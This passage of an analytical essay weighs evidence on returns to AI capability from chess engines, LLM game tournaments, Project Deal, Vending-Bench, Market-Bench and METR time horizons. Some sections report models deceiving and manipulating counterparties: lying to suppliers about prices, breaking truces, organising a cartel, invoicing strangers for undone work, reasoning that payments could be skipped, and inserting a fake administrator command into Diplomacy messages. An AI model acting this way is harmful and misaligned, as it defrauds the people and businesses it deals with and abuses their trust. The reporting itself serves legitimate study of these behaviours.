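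Engine developers get round this by starting games from openings that favour one side. The two engines play each opening twice, swapping sides, and the developers compare results over the pair. The Stockfish project's page *Useful data* reports paired matches between Stockfish 17 (2024) and Stockfish 14 (2021), with a minute per player plus 0.6 seconds a move. Stockfish 17 led by 164 Elo from unbalanced openings but by only 72 from balanced ones. Even from balanced openings, it won 13,475 pairs, lost 131 and tied 22,234.

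The project therefore also uses a rating that excludes tied pairs of games. It is 100 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, where winning or losing both games of a pair counts double. The choice of opening hardly changed Stockfish 17's lead on this scale, which was 221 points from unbalanced openings and 205 from balanced ones.

The same matches can also be used to measure how much extra thinking time helps, because the testers also let Stockfish 14 think for four to eight times as long as its opponent. The table gives its rating gain for each doubling of time. The two kinds of rating have different units, so gains can be compared only within each column.

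| Stockfish 14's basic time per game | Elo, balanced openings | Pair rating, balanced openings | Elo, unbalanced openings | Pair rating, unbalanced openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 40 seconds | 49 | 66 | 62 | 72 |
| From 40 to 80 seconds | 26 | 61 | 59 | 57 |
| From 60 to 240 seconds | 26 | 52 | 38 | 61 |
| From 240 to 480 seconds | 12 | 53 | 42 | 48 |

With balanced openings, the gain in ordinary Elo from each doubling of computing power falls by three-quarters between the first row and the last. The gain in pair rating falls by a fifth with balanced openings and by a third with unbalanced ones. Most of the apparent flattening in this range therefore comes from draws, but some of it is real.

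Hobbyists' tests are less reliable but cover a wider range of engines and speeds. In October 2021, the computer chess site rebel13.nl tested 11 engines, doubling their thinking time four times. Stockfish 14 gained 15 to 38 Elo per doubling, with draws in more than 80% of games. Fruit 2.1, an engine about 1,000 Elo weaker, gained 112 to 124 Elo per doubling, with no clear decline. Fruit's average gain is about 390 Elo per tenfold increase in thinking time, close to the 400 in the random-number model.

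At very low search sizes, returns increase at first. In *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, a thread on the forum TalkChess, a tester found that going from 200 to 400 positions per move added 111 Elo, while going from 800 to 1,600 added 404. The gains then shrank, falling to 201 Elo when going from 25,600 to 51,200. A test that covered only part of this range could therefore find either increasing or diminishing returns.

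Engines also seem to have come close to perfect play in chess endgames. Programmers have computed the correct result for every position with six or fewer pieces, and an engine can look these results up in tables. *Useful data* reports that access to the six-piece tables added about 16 Elo to Stockfish 11 but less than 3 to Stockfish 15, even from unbalanced openings. Stockfish 15 already played endgames so well that perfect information barely improved its results.

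Over the whole game, better methods still help a lot. To match Stockfish 17, Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as long in short games and, by the project's estimate, 16 times as long in longer ones. In a more extreme test, *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* gave Houdini 6, an older engine, 100 times as much thinking time as Stockfish 18. Stockfish still won by 65.5 to 34.5. A hundred games on one computer give only a rough estimate of its advantage, but the gap is too wide to be luck.

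Stockfish has kept improving even though it was already far stronger than any human player. The project reports gains of up to 46 Elo for version 17 over version 16, up to 46 for version 18 over 17, and up to 44 for version 19, released in September 2026, over 18. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rating list shows a smaller gain from version 16 to version 18, only 20 to 44 points depending on the length of the games, compared with a combined gain of up to 92 in the project's figures.

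### How complex is the real contest?

The computing power needed for perfect play depends on the game, and in Hex it was greater on larger boards. Jones fitted a single slope to all the boards, so an agent with twice its opponent's computing power had about the same advantage on each of them, provided that neither agent was close to random or perfect play. A leader's advantage can therefore last longer in a complex contest, because both sides need more computing power to play perfectly.

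People who hold the high-returns view can add that war, politics and business are far more complex than 9×9 Hex, so the best humans are probably nowhere near perfect play. But complexity also makes skill harder to gain. With a fixed amount of computing power, Hex agents played further from perfection as the board grew, and they needed more computing power before they improved on random moves at all. Hanania's claim that most problems are either too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to matter amounts to saying that they lie on the two flat parts of the curve, where more computing power barely improves play. In Hex, skill rises over a long stretch between those parts, but we can't infer from this where a military campaign or an election would fall, and the curves support neither view until someone can estimate that.

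Another unknown is how easily a weaker player can avoid losing, which can be easy even in a very complex contest. Stockfish 14 avoided defeat in 62% of its game pairs against a much better engine when they started from a balanced opening, but in only 15% when they started from unbalanced openings. A government that only has to stay in power may be like a player who needs a draw, in which case a cleverer opponent gains little. Two firms racing for the same patent cannot draw, so a small difference in skill is more likely to decide the result.

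The learning agents also practised in an exact copy of the contest they would face. Jones's 9×9 agents learned from up to two billion samples, and the largest Craftax run used 135 billion frames. Generals and company founders have no such simulator, and more computing power can't create one when nobody knows the rules well enough to write them down. These experiments therefore measure how much computing power improves skill when agents can practise almost without limit, which is the most favourable case for the high-returns view.

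## How much does a stronger AI model gain in strategy games?

The agents in the last section each learned a single game by playing it repeatedly. General-purpose language models can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and start playing, which is closer to how a person approaches a new game. When researchers have models of unequal ability play each other in this way, the better models tend to win clearly in complex games but may gain nothing in simple ones.

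### Betting games with new rules

For *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that invents two-player card games. The games resemble poker in that players bet on hidden cards and one player's gain is the other's loss. The program generated 12,351 candidates and rejected those that were lopsided or too long, leaving 2,000. The researchers then picked 50 of these that differed as much as possible.

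One of the 50 games uses a deck of eight cards and deals three to each player. The players bet, may risk a chip to peek at an opponent's card, draw another card and bet again. If either player holds a pair, both secretly choose to press, hold or bluff. The higher total wins the pot, but a pair of jacks adds three points and every king subtracts three. No model could have memorised a strategy for this game, because the program had just generated it.

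Twelve models played 40,412 matches, each a single deal, with no memory of earlier matches. Opponents played deals in pairs, swapping seats between the two, so neither benefited from the better position. The researchers estimated each model's strength as its average margin in chips, adjusted for the opponents it faced. The margin is one player's gain minus the other's, so winning three chips gives a margin of six.

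OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model, came last, 3.3 chips a game behind Astra. Most of that gap is between Llama and the next-weakest model, Qwen 3.5, so the table gives the gap with and without Llama.

| Games | Best to worst model, chips per game | Best to second-worst model, chips per game |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Eight hardest | 5.6 | 2.7 |
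| Eight in which a good move depends most on later play | 5.2 | 3.2 |

The gap on the eight hardest games is 1.7 times the overall gap, but this overstates the effect of difficulty. Some hard games have larger stakes, and once Shadarevian and colleagues put all the games on one scale, the ratio fell to 1.35. Their measure of difficulty also gives extra weight to features that separated the models in this tournament. The last row of the table avoids this weighting problem because the researchers chose those games without looking at any model's results.

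The six leading models, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are too close in strength to rank from the data, even on the hardest games. Three of them played in the spring of 2026, and the other three, which are newer, played in September. In direct play, Astra beat the older GPT-5.4 by only 0.02 chips a game.

This could be a sign of diminishing returns to intelligence, but the leading models also have little left to gain in many of the games. The researchers solved 27 of the 50 games by computing an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, nobody can beat an equilibrium strategy on average. Five leading models broke even against such a strategy, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. Astra chose a move that lost no value in 99.1% of the decisions the researchers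 could score. Most of the hardest games are too large to solve, so nobody knows how much models could still improve at them.

### Why the gap widens when moves depend on later play

To measure how far a decision depends on later play, Shadarevian and colleagues simulated each legal action under 360 combinations of hidden cards, opponents and later choices, then calculated how much the comparison between the actions varied across the combinations. A player can follow a simple rule and never call a bet with a weak hand if calling loses in nearly every case. But if the call wins only when the player draws a good card and the opponent then folds, the player has to weigh several possible futures.

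The top six models' lead over the bottom three was 1.9 chips a game larger in the third of games with the most of this dependence than in the third with the least. The weak models also made cruder mistakes. More than half of their deficit came from deals in which they held weak hands, and their most damaging error was calling bets with those hands. The leading models rarely made this error, and differed from one another mainly in hard games with many possible continuations.

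The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Another AI model graded 9,778 moves from 0 to 3 for how far ahead the player had planned. An extra point was associated with 0.93 more chips in the games that depended most on later play than in the others. This is only a correlation, and the measure of dependence on later play also counts uncertainty about hidden cards. A one-move bet on a hidden coin would get the highest score on that measure, although it requires no planning. The lead therefore comes from some mixture of planning ahead and reasoning about hidden information.

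Reasoning about the opponent brought no detectable benefit, perhaps because a single deal reveals so little. But in a separate test against fixed programs, telling models the program's strategy raised their margin by about 0.7 chips a game, more than the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B, a mid-ranking model. Extra thinking time added between 0.06 and 0.53 chips, and the gain was statistically significant for only one of four model families. This supports the low-returns claim that missing information can limit results more than a lack of intelligence.

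Good reasoning can backfire against a poor player. In one small game, Astra worked out the equilibrium strategy, which includes frequent bluffs. Llama called every time, so Astra lost six chips with each bluff. GPT-5.4 did better because its choices happened to suit its opponents.

### A game of persuasion and votes

The game in *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), modelled on the television show *Survivor*, consists mostly of talking, whereas a player in these card games cannot talk its way out of a bad position. Seven models with anonymous names hold private conversations, make speeches and vote one player out, repeating this until two remain. The five eliminated players then choose the winner, so a finalist needs votes from players it may have helped to eliminate.

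Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and estimated each model's strength with a seven-player version of the Bradley-Terry model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked highest at 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 at 3.10 and GPT-5.3-codex at 2.86. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with the one in seven expected by chance.

The lead over GPT-5.2 corresponds to a 64% chance of finishing ahead in a direct comparison, or about 100 Elo. The third-ranked model would beat Kimi K2.5, in 23rd place, 78% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, in 42nd place, 92% of the time.

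Some of OpenAI's success may come from favouritism. Eliminated models were 8.3 percentage points more likely than others to vote for a finalist from their own company, and 15.7 points more likely when the company was OpenAI. But a single OpenAI model among the five voters would add only about 0.16 of a vote on average, which is too little to explain GPT-5.5's lead. Favouritism also cannot explain the lead over GPT-5.2, which is also an OpenAI model.

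### Simple games and small models

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*. They tested ten publicly downloadable models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models played five single-round textbook games, and every pairing played 300 times. Across all five games, the correlation between a model's size and its payoff was only 0.37, so size accounts for about 14% of the variation in payoffs.

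| Game | What each player decides | Lowest and highest average payoff (scale of 0 to 100) | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Whether to dare or give way | 69.6 to 87.5 | Granite 4.1 3B |
| Colonel Blotto | How to divide troops among battlefields | 48.5 to 50.6 | Granite 4.1 3B |
| Cournot duopoly | How much to produce, when more output lowers the price | 7.8 to 48.9 | Llama 3.3 70B |
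| Stag Hunt | Whether to risk cooperating or play safe | 56.1 to 77.2 | Qwen 3.5 35B |
| Vickrey auction | How much to bid, when the winner pays the second-highest bid | 69.4 to 74.3 | Granite 4.1 3B |

One of the two smallest models came first in three of the five games, though in Colonel Blotto its lead was negligible. This seems to conflict with the other two experiments, and there are three possible explanations.

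The most convincing explanation is that most of these games are too simple to reward extra ability. In a Vickrey auction the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, and a cleverer model cannot beat a small one that does this. The Cournot game requires some calculation, and its correlation between model size and payoff was 0.66, compared with 0.24 in Colonel Blotto and 0.12 in Stag Hunt. Shadarevian and colleagues found the same pattern, as the gaps between models were small in easy games and wide in hard ones.

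Size is also a poor measure of capability. Llama 3.3 70B was the largest of the ten models and the best at the Cournot game, but in the generated card games it finished far behind Gemma 4 31B, which is less than half its size. Size predicts results better among models that share a training method. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) matched four sizes of Qwen 2.5 against a fixed opponent in six games, including poker and the war game Stratego. Win rates rose with each increase in size, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, although each rate is based on only 20 matches.

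The third explanation is that players in Chicken and Stag Hunt have partly shared interests, so temperament matters as well as skill. The 8-billion-parameter Granite model dared in 96% of its games of Chicken and earned 69.6, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never dared and earned about 87. But shared interests alone do not erase a stronger model's advantage. Shadarevian and colleagues found that in a market game and a negotiation, where both sides could gain, the models finished in much the same order as in the card games. The models had almost identical results in Colonel Blotto, where interests are wholly opposed.

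### Diplomacy and Civilization

Some longer games let players reinvest their gains, which makes them more relevant to the dispute about power. In Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers of the early twentieth century. They negotiate in private, then write orders that all take effect at once. Each supply centre a player holds supports one army or fleet, so early conquests help with later ones. A player who holds 18 centres wins.

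Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had each model play France in 20 games of Diplomacy against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. A model's score was the number of years it survived, up to 25, plus the supply centres it held at the end and a bonus for winning early. Among the twelve models with published scores, OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 and Google's Gemma 3 12B last with 29.4. Scores correlated at 0.65 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

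Duffy and colleagues found that models differed less than on ordinary language benchmarks, and suggested that strategic reasoning may stop improving at a fairly small scale. But the scoring understates the differences, because a player gets 25 points just for surviving to the final year. Above that baseline, o3 earned about 16 points and Gemma about 4.

Some of the gap may also come from a greater willingness to attack rather than better strategy. Weaker models often ordered their armies to stay put. With instructions that strongly urged it to attack, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France instead of three.

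Negotiation seems to have reduced the strongest model's lead. With negotiation allowed, o3 scored 0.65 points more than Kimi K2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without negotiation, it led by 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suspect that the alliances that protected o3 also made it reluctant to take its neighbours' territory.

There is much less evidence from Civilization VI, in which players build an empire from a single city. In *CivBench* (2026), four models won 3 of 23 games between them. Claude Opus 4.6 won two of eight, Gemini 3.1 Pro won one of six, Kimi K2.5 lost its only game, and GPT-5.4 lost all eight despite its high rank in the card games. These are too few games to rank the models, since even a model with a 25% chance of winning each game would lose eight in a row about 10% of the time.

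### Do weaker players unite against a stronger one?

People who hold the low-returns view expect rivals to combine against whoever pulls ahead. Players in *Agent Island* can do this, because they can vote out the strongest player at any point. If they had voted out GPT-5.5 as often as anyone else, it would have reached the final in two games out of seven, or 29%. It won 45% of its games, so it must have reached the final at least that often, which means the other players voted it out less often than chance would predict.

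Players did form alliances. In one game that Murphy reproduces, three players agreed not to vote against one another and removed a fourth, who had accused two of them of coordinating. Those two later voted out their ally and met in the final. But players were anonymous and began every game as strangers, so they could not recognise a strong opponent by reputation, whereas governments and companies usually know who their most powerful rivals are.

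Everyone can see who is ahead in Diplomacy, but the evidence on whether the other players unite against the leader is mixed. Duffy and colleagues report that the others typically view a player less favorably as its army grows, which is what a coalition would need. They also found that growing powers came to see everyone as an enemy, while the others stayed closer to neutral. In one game, Kimi K2, playing Turkey, gave up Constantinople to get a ceasefire with o3, playing Russia, although it could have defended the city. When o3 went on to destroy Kimi, Kimi gave o3 information about Italy's plans.

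Models also break the promises that coalitions depend on. In a smaller set of games, four models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack and 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units. These figures include failures to act, so some of the broken promises may reflect incompetence rather than betrayal. In another war game, *Age of LLM* (2026), pairs of models could exchange messages and offer ceasefires. They negotiated constantly but almost never reached a deal.

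Persuasion can also break up a coalition. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, then gave Turkey one round of negotiation to change their minds. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 did this best, while GPT-4.1-mini had little success with ordinary arguments. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness. All six opponents were copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, so the result may reflect that model's gullibility more than how coalitions behave in general. Weak models currently seem bad at uniting against a leader, but more capable rivals might keep their agreements and resist manipulation better.

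### Objections

The generated card games are very short. Longer games might widen the gap, since the stronger models gained most where later play mattered, but they also give slower players time to learn. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared people with language models in repeated play against programmed opponents. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 detected the simpler programs' patterns sooner than people did, but people eventually won about as often. An early lead matters only if the faster learner can use it before the others catch up.

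Another objection is that models may have trained on similar games. Shadarevian and colleagues tested this by predicting how the models would rank on ten newly generated games, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results (1 is perfect agreement). They then built six games of other kinds, including a board game with hidden territory, and the combined ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the original. Once they allowed for a game's other features, its resemblance to poker made no difference to how well it reproduced the ranking. These results rule out memorised solutions, but the models may still have learned general lessons from the vast amount of writing about games, and those lessons may be less useful in a contest that nobody has described before.

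The games' fixed rules are a harder limitation to dismiss. In the card games, models choose from a menu of legal actions, so a cleverer player cannot win by inventing a new one. The Diplomacy experiment suggests how much this could matter. When Duffy and colleagues told the model playing Turkey to insert a fake administrator's command into its messages, it shifted the other players' allegiance more than twice as far as the best ordinary method of persuasion. Because the researchers supplied the trick, the result does not show that a stronger model would have found it.

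Players in the card games also start with equal chips. Struggles for power rarely start with equal resources, and an AI system trying to gain influence might have far less than its opponents. A model that wins by one chip from an equal start might still lose to a weaker opponent with twice its chips. None of these tournaments measured how large a resource disadvantage a stronger model could overcome.

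## How much does a stronger AI model gain in bargaining and business?

Contests scored in money come closer to measuring strategic return than card games scored in chips, because money, unlike chips, can buy stock, advertising or a better AI model. In a market for real goods, a stronger model got prices 12% to 13% better than a weaker one. In a simulated market where agents could reinvest their profits, the best model earned about 22 times as much as the median competitor.

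### Project Deal

In *Project Deal*, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026, 69 employees let AI agents trade their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then advertised items, made offers and haggled on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

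Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know how the markets differed. One of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that participants actually exchanged the goods in its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000 in total.

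To estimate the effect of the stronger model, Anthropic compared the same person's number of deals, and the same item's price, under different models.

| Result | Effect of having Opus rather than Haiku | As a percentage | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 37% of the average | Yes |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 13% of the mean price | Yes |
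| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 12% of the mean price | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | – | No |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | – | No |

The mean price was $20.05, and the average participant made about 5.7 deals per market, counting both purchases and sales. An advantage of about $2.50 per deal therefore adds up to roughly $15 per market. The estimated price effects may be somewhat too large, because Opus agents could also have been better at choosing which deals to pursue.

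Some of Anthropic's other figures make the gap look wider. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku as the seller's agent and $65 with Opus, but the average difference across the 44 items that sold once under each model was only $3.64. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those averages cover different items. With the item held constant, the estimated difference is $2.45, less than half the $5.55 between the two averages.

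Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for about $26 more to begin with.

People with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. This weakens the argument that returns will be low because losers will respond to a stronger rival, since people who don't know they are losing have no reason to switch to a better agent.

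The experiment compared only two models, so it can't show whether the next improvement would add more or less than this one.

### The limit on a single bargain

Suppose the owner of a bicycle would accept any price above $40, and a buyer would pay up to $70. A sale creates a surplus of $30, and the price only determines how they split it. Equally skilled agents might settle on $55, which gives each side $15. A perfect negotiator for the seller could push the price almost to $70 and gain almost $30, nearly twice as much. No agent, however intelligent, can gain more than the surplus from this bargain, so returns to bargaining skill must eventually diminish.

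A stronger agent can still gain by finding more bargains, as the Opus agents apparently did, or by finding a buyer who values the bicycle more. It can also lie about the bicycle's condition, so that the buyer pays more than it is worth to them. The limit therefore applies only if both sides know what they are trading and are free to refuse.

### Running a vending machine for a year

Agents that run a business make many deals in a row and can spend the profit from one on the next. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested this by having models run a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and some got stuck in loops and rarely recovered.

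Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since made the test harder with *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Demand depends on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

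The table gives the scores of some successive models from three families.

| Family | Oldest | Second | Third | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5.5: $7,524 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $9,619 | GPT-6 Astra: $15,515 | GPT-6 Sol: $14,428 |
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.6: $8,018 | Opus 4.7: $10,937 | Opus 5: $11,182 | Opus 5.5: $9,235 |
| Grok | Grok 4.3: $35 | Grok 4.5: $3,887 | Grok 4.6: $9,047 | Grok 4.7: $10,537 |

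Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the record scores and found that they rose by $822 a month. The percentage gain is therefore shrinking, since $822 is about 10% of Opus 4.6's balance but only 5% of Astra's. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, as the next section explains, so returns in this business are diminishing relative to task length.

This is not because models have run out of room to improve. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's result.

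The scores also exclude the cost of running the models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the fees for one simulated year at $810 for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees cuts Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381, which is well within the margin of error.

Newer models sometimes earn less. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Petersson (2026), in a talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, reported that Opus 4.8 had done worse than Opus 4.7. He linked that drop to Anthropic's removal of training meant to develop business skills. If he is right, earnings here depend on specialised training as well as general intelligence.

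Andon Labs says the best models work steadily all year and are good at getting low prices from suppliers, sometimes by lying. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price, a saving of 26%.

### Rival machines and broken agreements

In the Arena version of the test, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and send money, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

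GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed in July 2026. They had information that their rivals were AI systems, but not which ones. TechFeed reported that Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200.

The models repeatedly agreed on prices and then broke the agreements. In a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quoted, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its profit per bottle by only 1.5%, from 65 cents to 64, but made it the cheapest seller. This is a reward for rank, where a tiny difference can win most of the customers. However, the trick requires little intelligence and works only until the others respond.

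TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over six games, compared with $655 for Sol, but still finished behind Sol.

In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The table compares what models earned alone and against rivals.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Difference |
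|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Every model earned less against rivals than it did alone. In September, the strongest model, GPT-6 Sol, made 37% more than the runner-up when each model played alone, but 30% more in the Arena. In July, the model with the higher solo score came second in the Arena. These results fit the low-returns view, which predicts that rivals will narrow a leader's margin, but a handful of games is too few to establish by how much.

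A model can also profit from its rivals. In an earlier Arena test, Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel, steered competitors to expensive suppliers and sold them chocolate bars at a markup when they badly needed stock, according to Tangermann in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

### Twenty retailers

*Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) put 20 models in one market, each starting with 22,500 in simulated money. In every round, the models bid for a limited supply of goods, then set retail prices and wrote an advertising slogan. Simulated buyers were more likely to notice retailers whose slogans suited their tastes, and bought from the cheapest one they noticed that had stock. The researchers repeated the six-round contest ten times.

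Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of 36,589 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made 26,104. Together they took more than half of all the profit, while the median model made about 1,650. Gemini 2.5 Pro's money grew by the equivalent of 17% a round, and the median model's by about 1%.

The researchers attribute much of this gap to reinvestment. A retailer that won stock early had more money for the next auction, while one that won none had nothing to sell. The four richest retailers' share of all money rose from 23% to 33%. But a model that is better in every round would also pull further ahead, even if its earlier profits did not help it. Profit margins shrank as competition intensified, and the retailers' ranking kept changing, so winning early did not guarantee a retailer its position.

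As in the simple games in the last section, model size predicted success poorly. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, earned 7,565, more than five times as much as a model with 300 billion. One mid-sized model earned nothing because it never submitted a valid bid. Some of the inequality therefore reflects basic failures by weak models, and we can learn little from it about what intelligence beyond the human level would add.

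### What reinvestment adds

An invented example shows how much a stronger model's gains depend on reinvestment. Suppose an ordinary trader breaks even on every deal, while a trader with a stronger model makes 10% on each stake. Both start with $1,000. The table shows how much the stronger trader has if it stakes $1,000 each time, everything it has, or everything up to a market limit of $5,000.

| Deals | Same stake each time | Everything reinvested | Reinvested up to $5,000 |
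|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2,000 | $2,594 | $2,594 |
| 50 | $6,000 | $117,391 | $21,554 |
| 100 | $11,000 | $13.8 million | $46,554 |

The trader's skill is the same in all three columns. Without reinvestment, its money grows in a straight line, and with full reinvestment, its gains compound. In the last column, the gains stop compounding after 17 deals because the trader has nowhere else to invest its money. A vending machine business is probably similar to this last case, since one machine can serve only so many customers. Vending-Bench 2 therefore cannot measure how far a model's wealth would grow if it could open more machines or buy out its rivals.

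The result also depends on what the 10% refers to. If the weaker trader makes 5% per deal and the stronger one makes a tenth more, or 5.5%, then after 100 fully reinvested deals the stronger trader is only 1.6 times as rich. Project Deal instead measured an advantage in price, whose effect on profit depends on the seller's profit margin. If sales volume and costs stay the same, a 13% higher selling price doubles the profit of a shop that keeps 13% of its revenue as profit, but adds only 26% to the profit of one that keeps half.

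### Real businesses

So far, AI systems that run real businesses have mostly lost money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300 and a computer for 72 hours. None earned any revenue, and one sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done.

In December 2026, Andon Labs published a similar test with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000 per business (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing. Fable made 11 sales but lost an average of $203, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Few human founders would make a profit in three days either, and when no model does, the score favors whichever spends least. This ranking is therefore almost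 no evidence about returns to intelligence.

Longer trials are harder to interpret. Andon Labs had Gemini 3.1 Pro run a café in Stockholm, and it lost about $6,000 in under three months. The café seemed to do better after GPT-5.5 took over, but Gemini had run it during the unusual publicity of the café's launch, so Petersson cautions against comparing the two directly.

High profits normally attract new competitors, who then reduce those profits, but none of these experiments let new competitors enter the market. Competitors could also buy the same model. In Project Deal, a Haiku user could have removed the disadvantage by switching to Opus. The advantage would therefore last only while the better model was secret, scarce or too expensive, or while the people losing to it didn't notice.

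Reputation hardly mattered either. The Arena models concealed their identities with human names, and Market-Bench's buyers did not remember earlier purchases. If a real company broke 11 agreements, others might refuse to make any more with it. It could also face prosecution, since price-fixing is illegal in the United States, as Opus 5 noted before proposing similar schemes. Models may behave differently when the consequences are real. Petersson quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated.

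The longest of these contests between rivals covered one simulated year, with the same competitors throughout. In the example above, full reinvestment makes the trader about 30% richer than a fixed stake does after 10 deals, and more than 1,000 times richer after 100. The two sides disagree about whether a stronger model could keep its edge for that long while rivals copied its methods and bought better models of their own. No experiment has yet run long enough to test this.

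## Does AI performance keep growing on long and open-ended tasks?

A model can compound its gains over a hundred deals only if it stays competent through all of them. People who hold the low-returns view expect an advantage in short, well-defined tasks to fade as tasks get longer and goals get vaguer. Length and vagueness have turned out to be different problems. The length of computer-marked tasks that AI models can manage has been growing about tenfold a year, but agents still do badly at research that only an expert can judge.

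### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, gives people and AI agents the same tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR processed the 228 tasks in its public data. METR times engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts in total, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks with no valid timings, it used an expert's figure instead. AI agents then make several attempts at each task, and a program marks the results regardless of how long the AI took.

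METR then fits a curve for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks lengthen. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%.

METR's figures for GPT-5, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), show a 50% chance of success on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% chance on tasks of 25 minutes. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are therefore 4 at 25 minutes and 1 at 137 minutes, so they fall by about 43% each time the task doubles in length. If that rate holds for longer tasks, GPT-5 would succeed about 36% of the time on a task of four and a half hours.

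A long task has to be one connected piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times. The people METR times are skilled but new to the task. An experienced employee who already knew the code would often be faster, so a 27-hour horizon corresponds to less than 27 hours of that employee's work.

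### How fast the horizon has grown

In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best models could then complete tasks of about an hour. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours.

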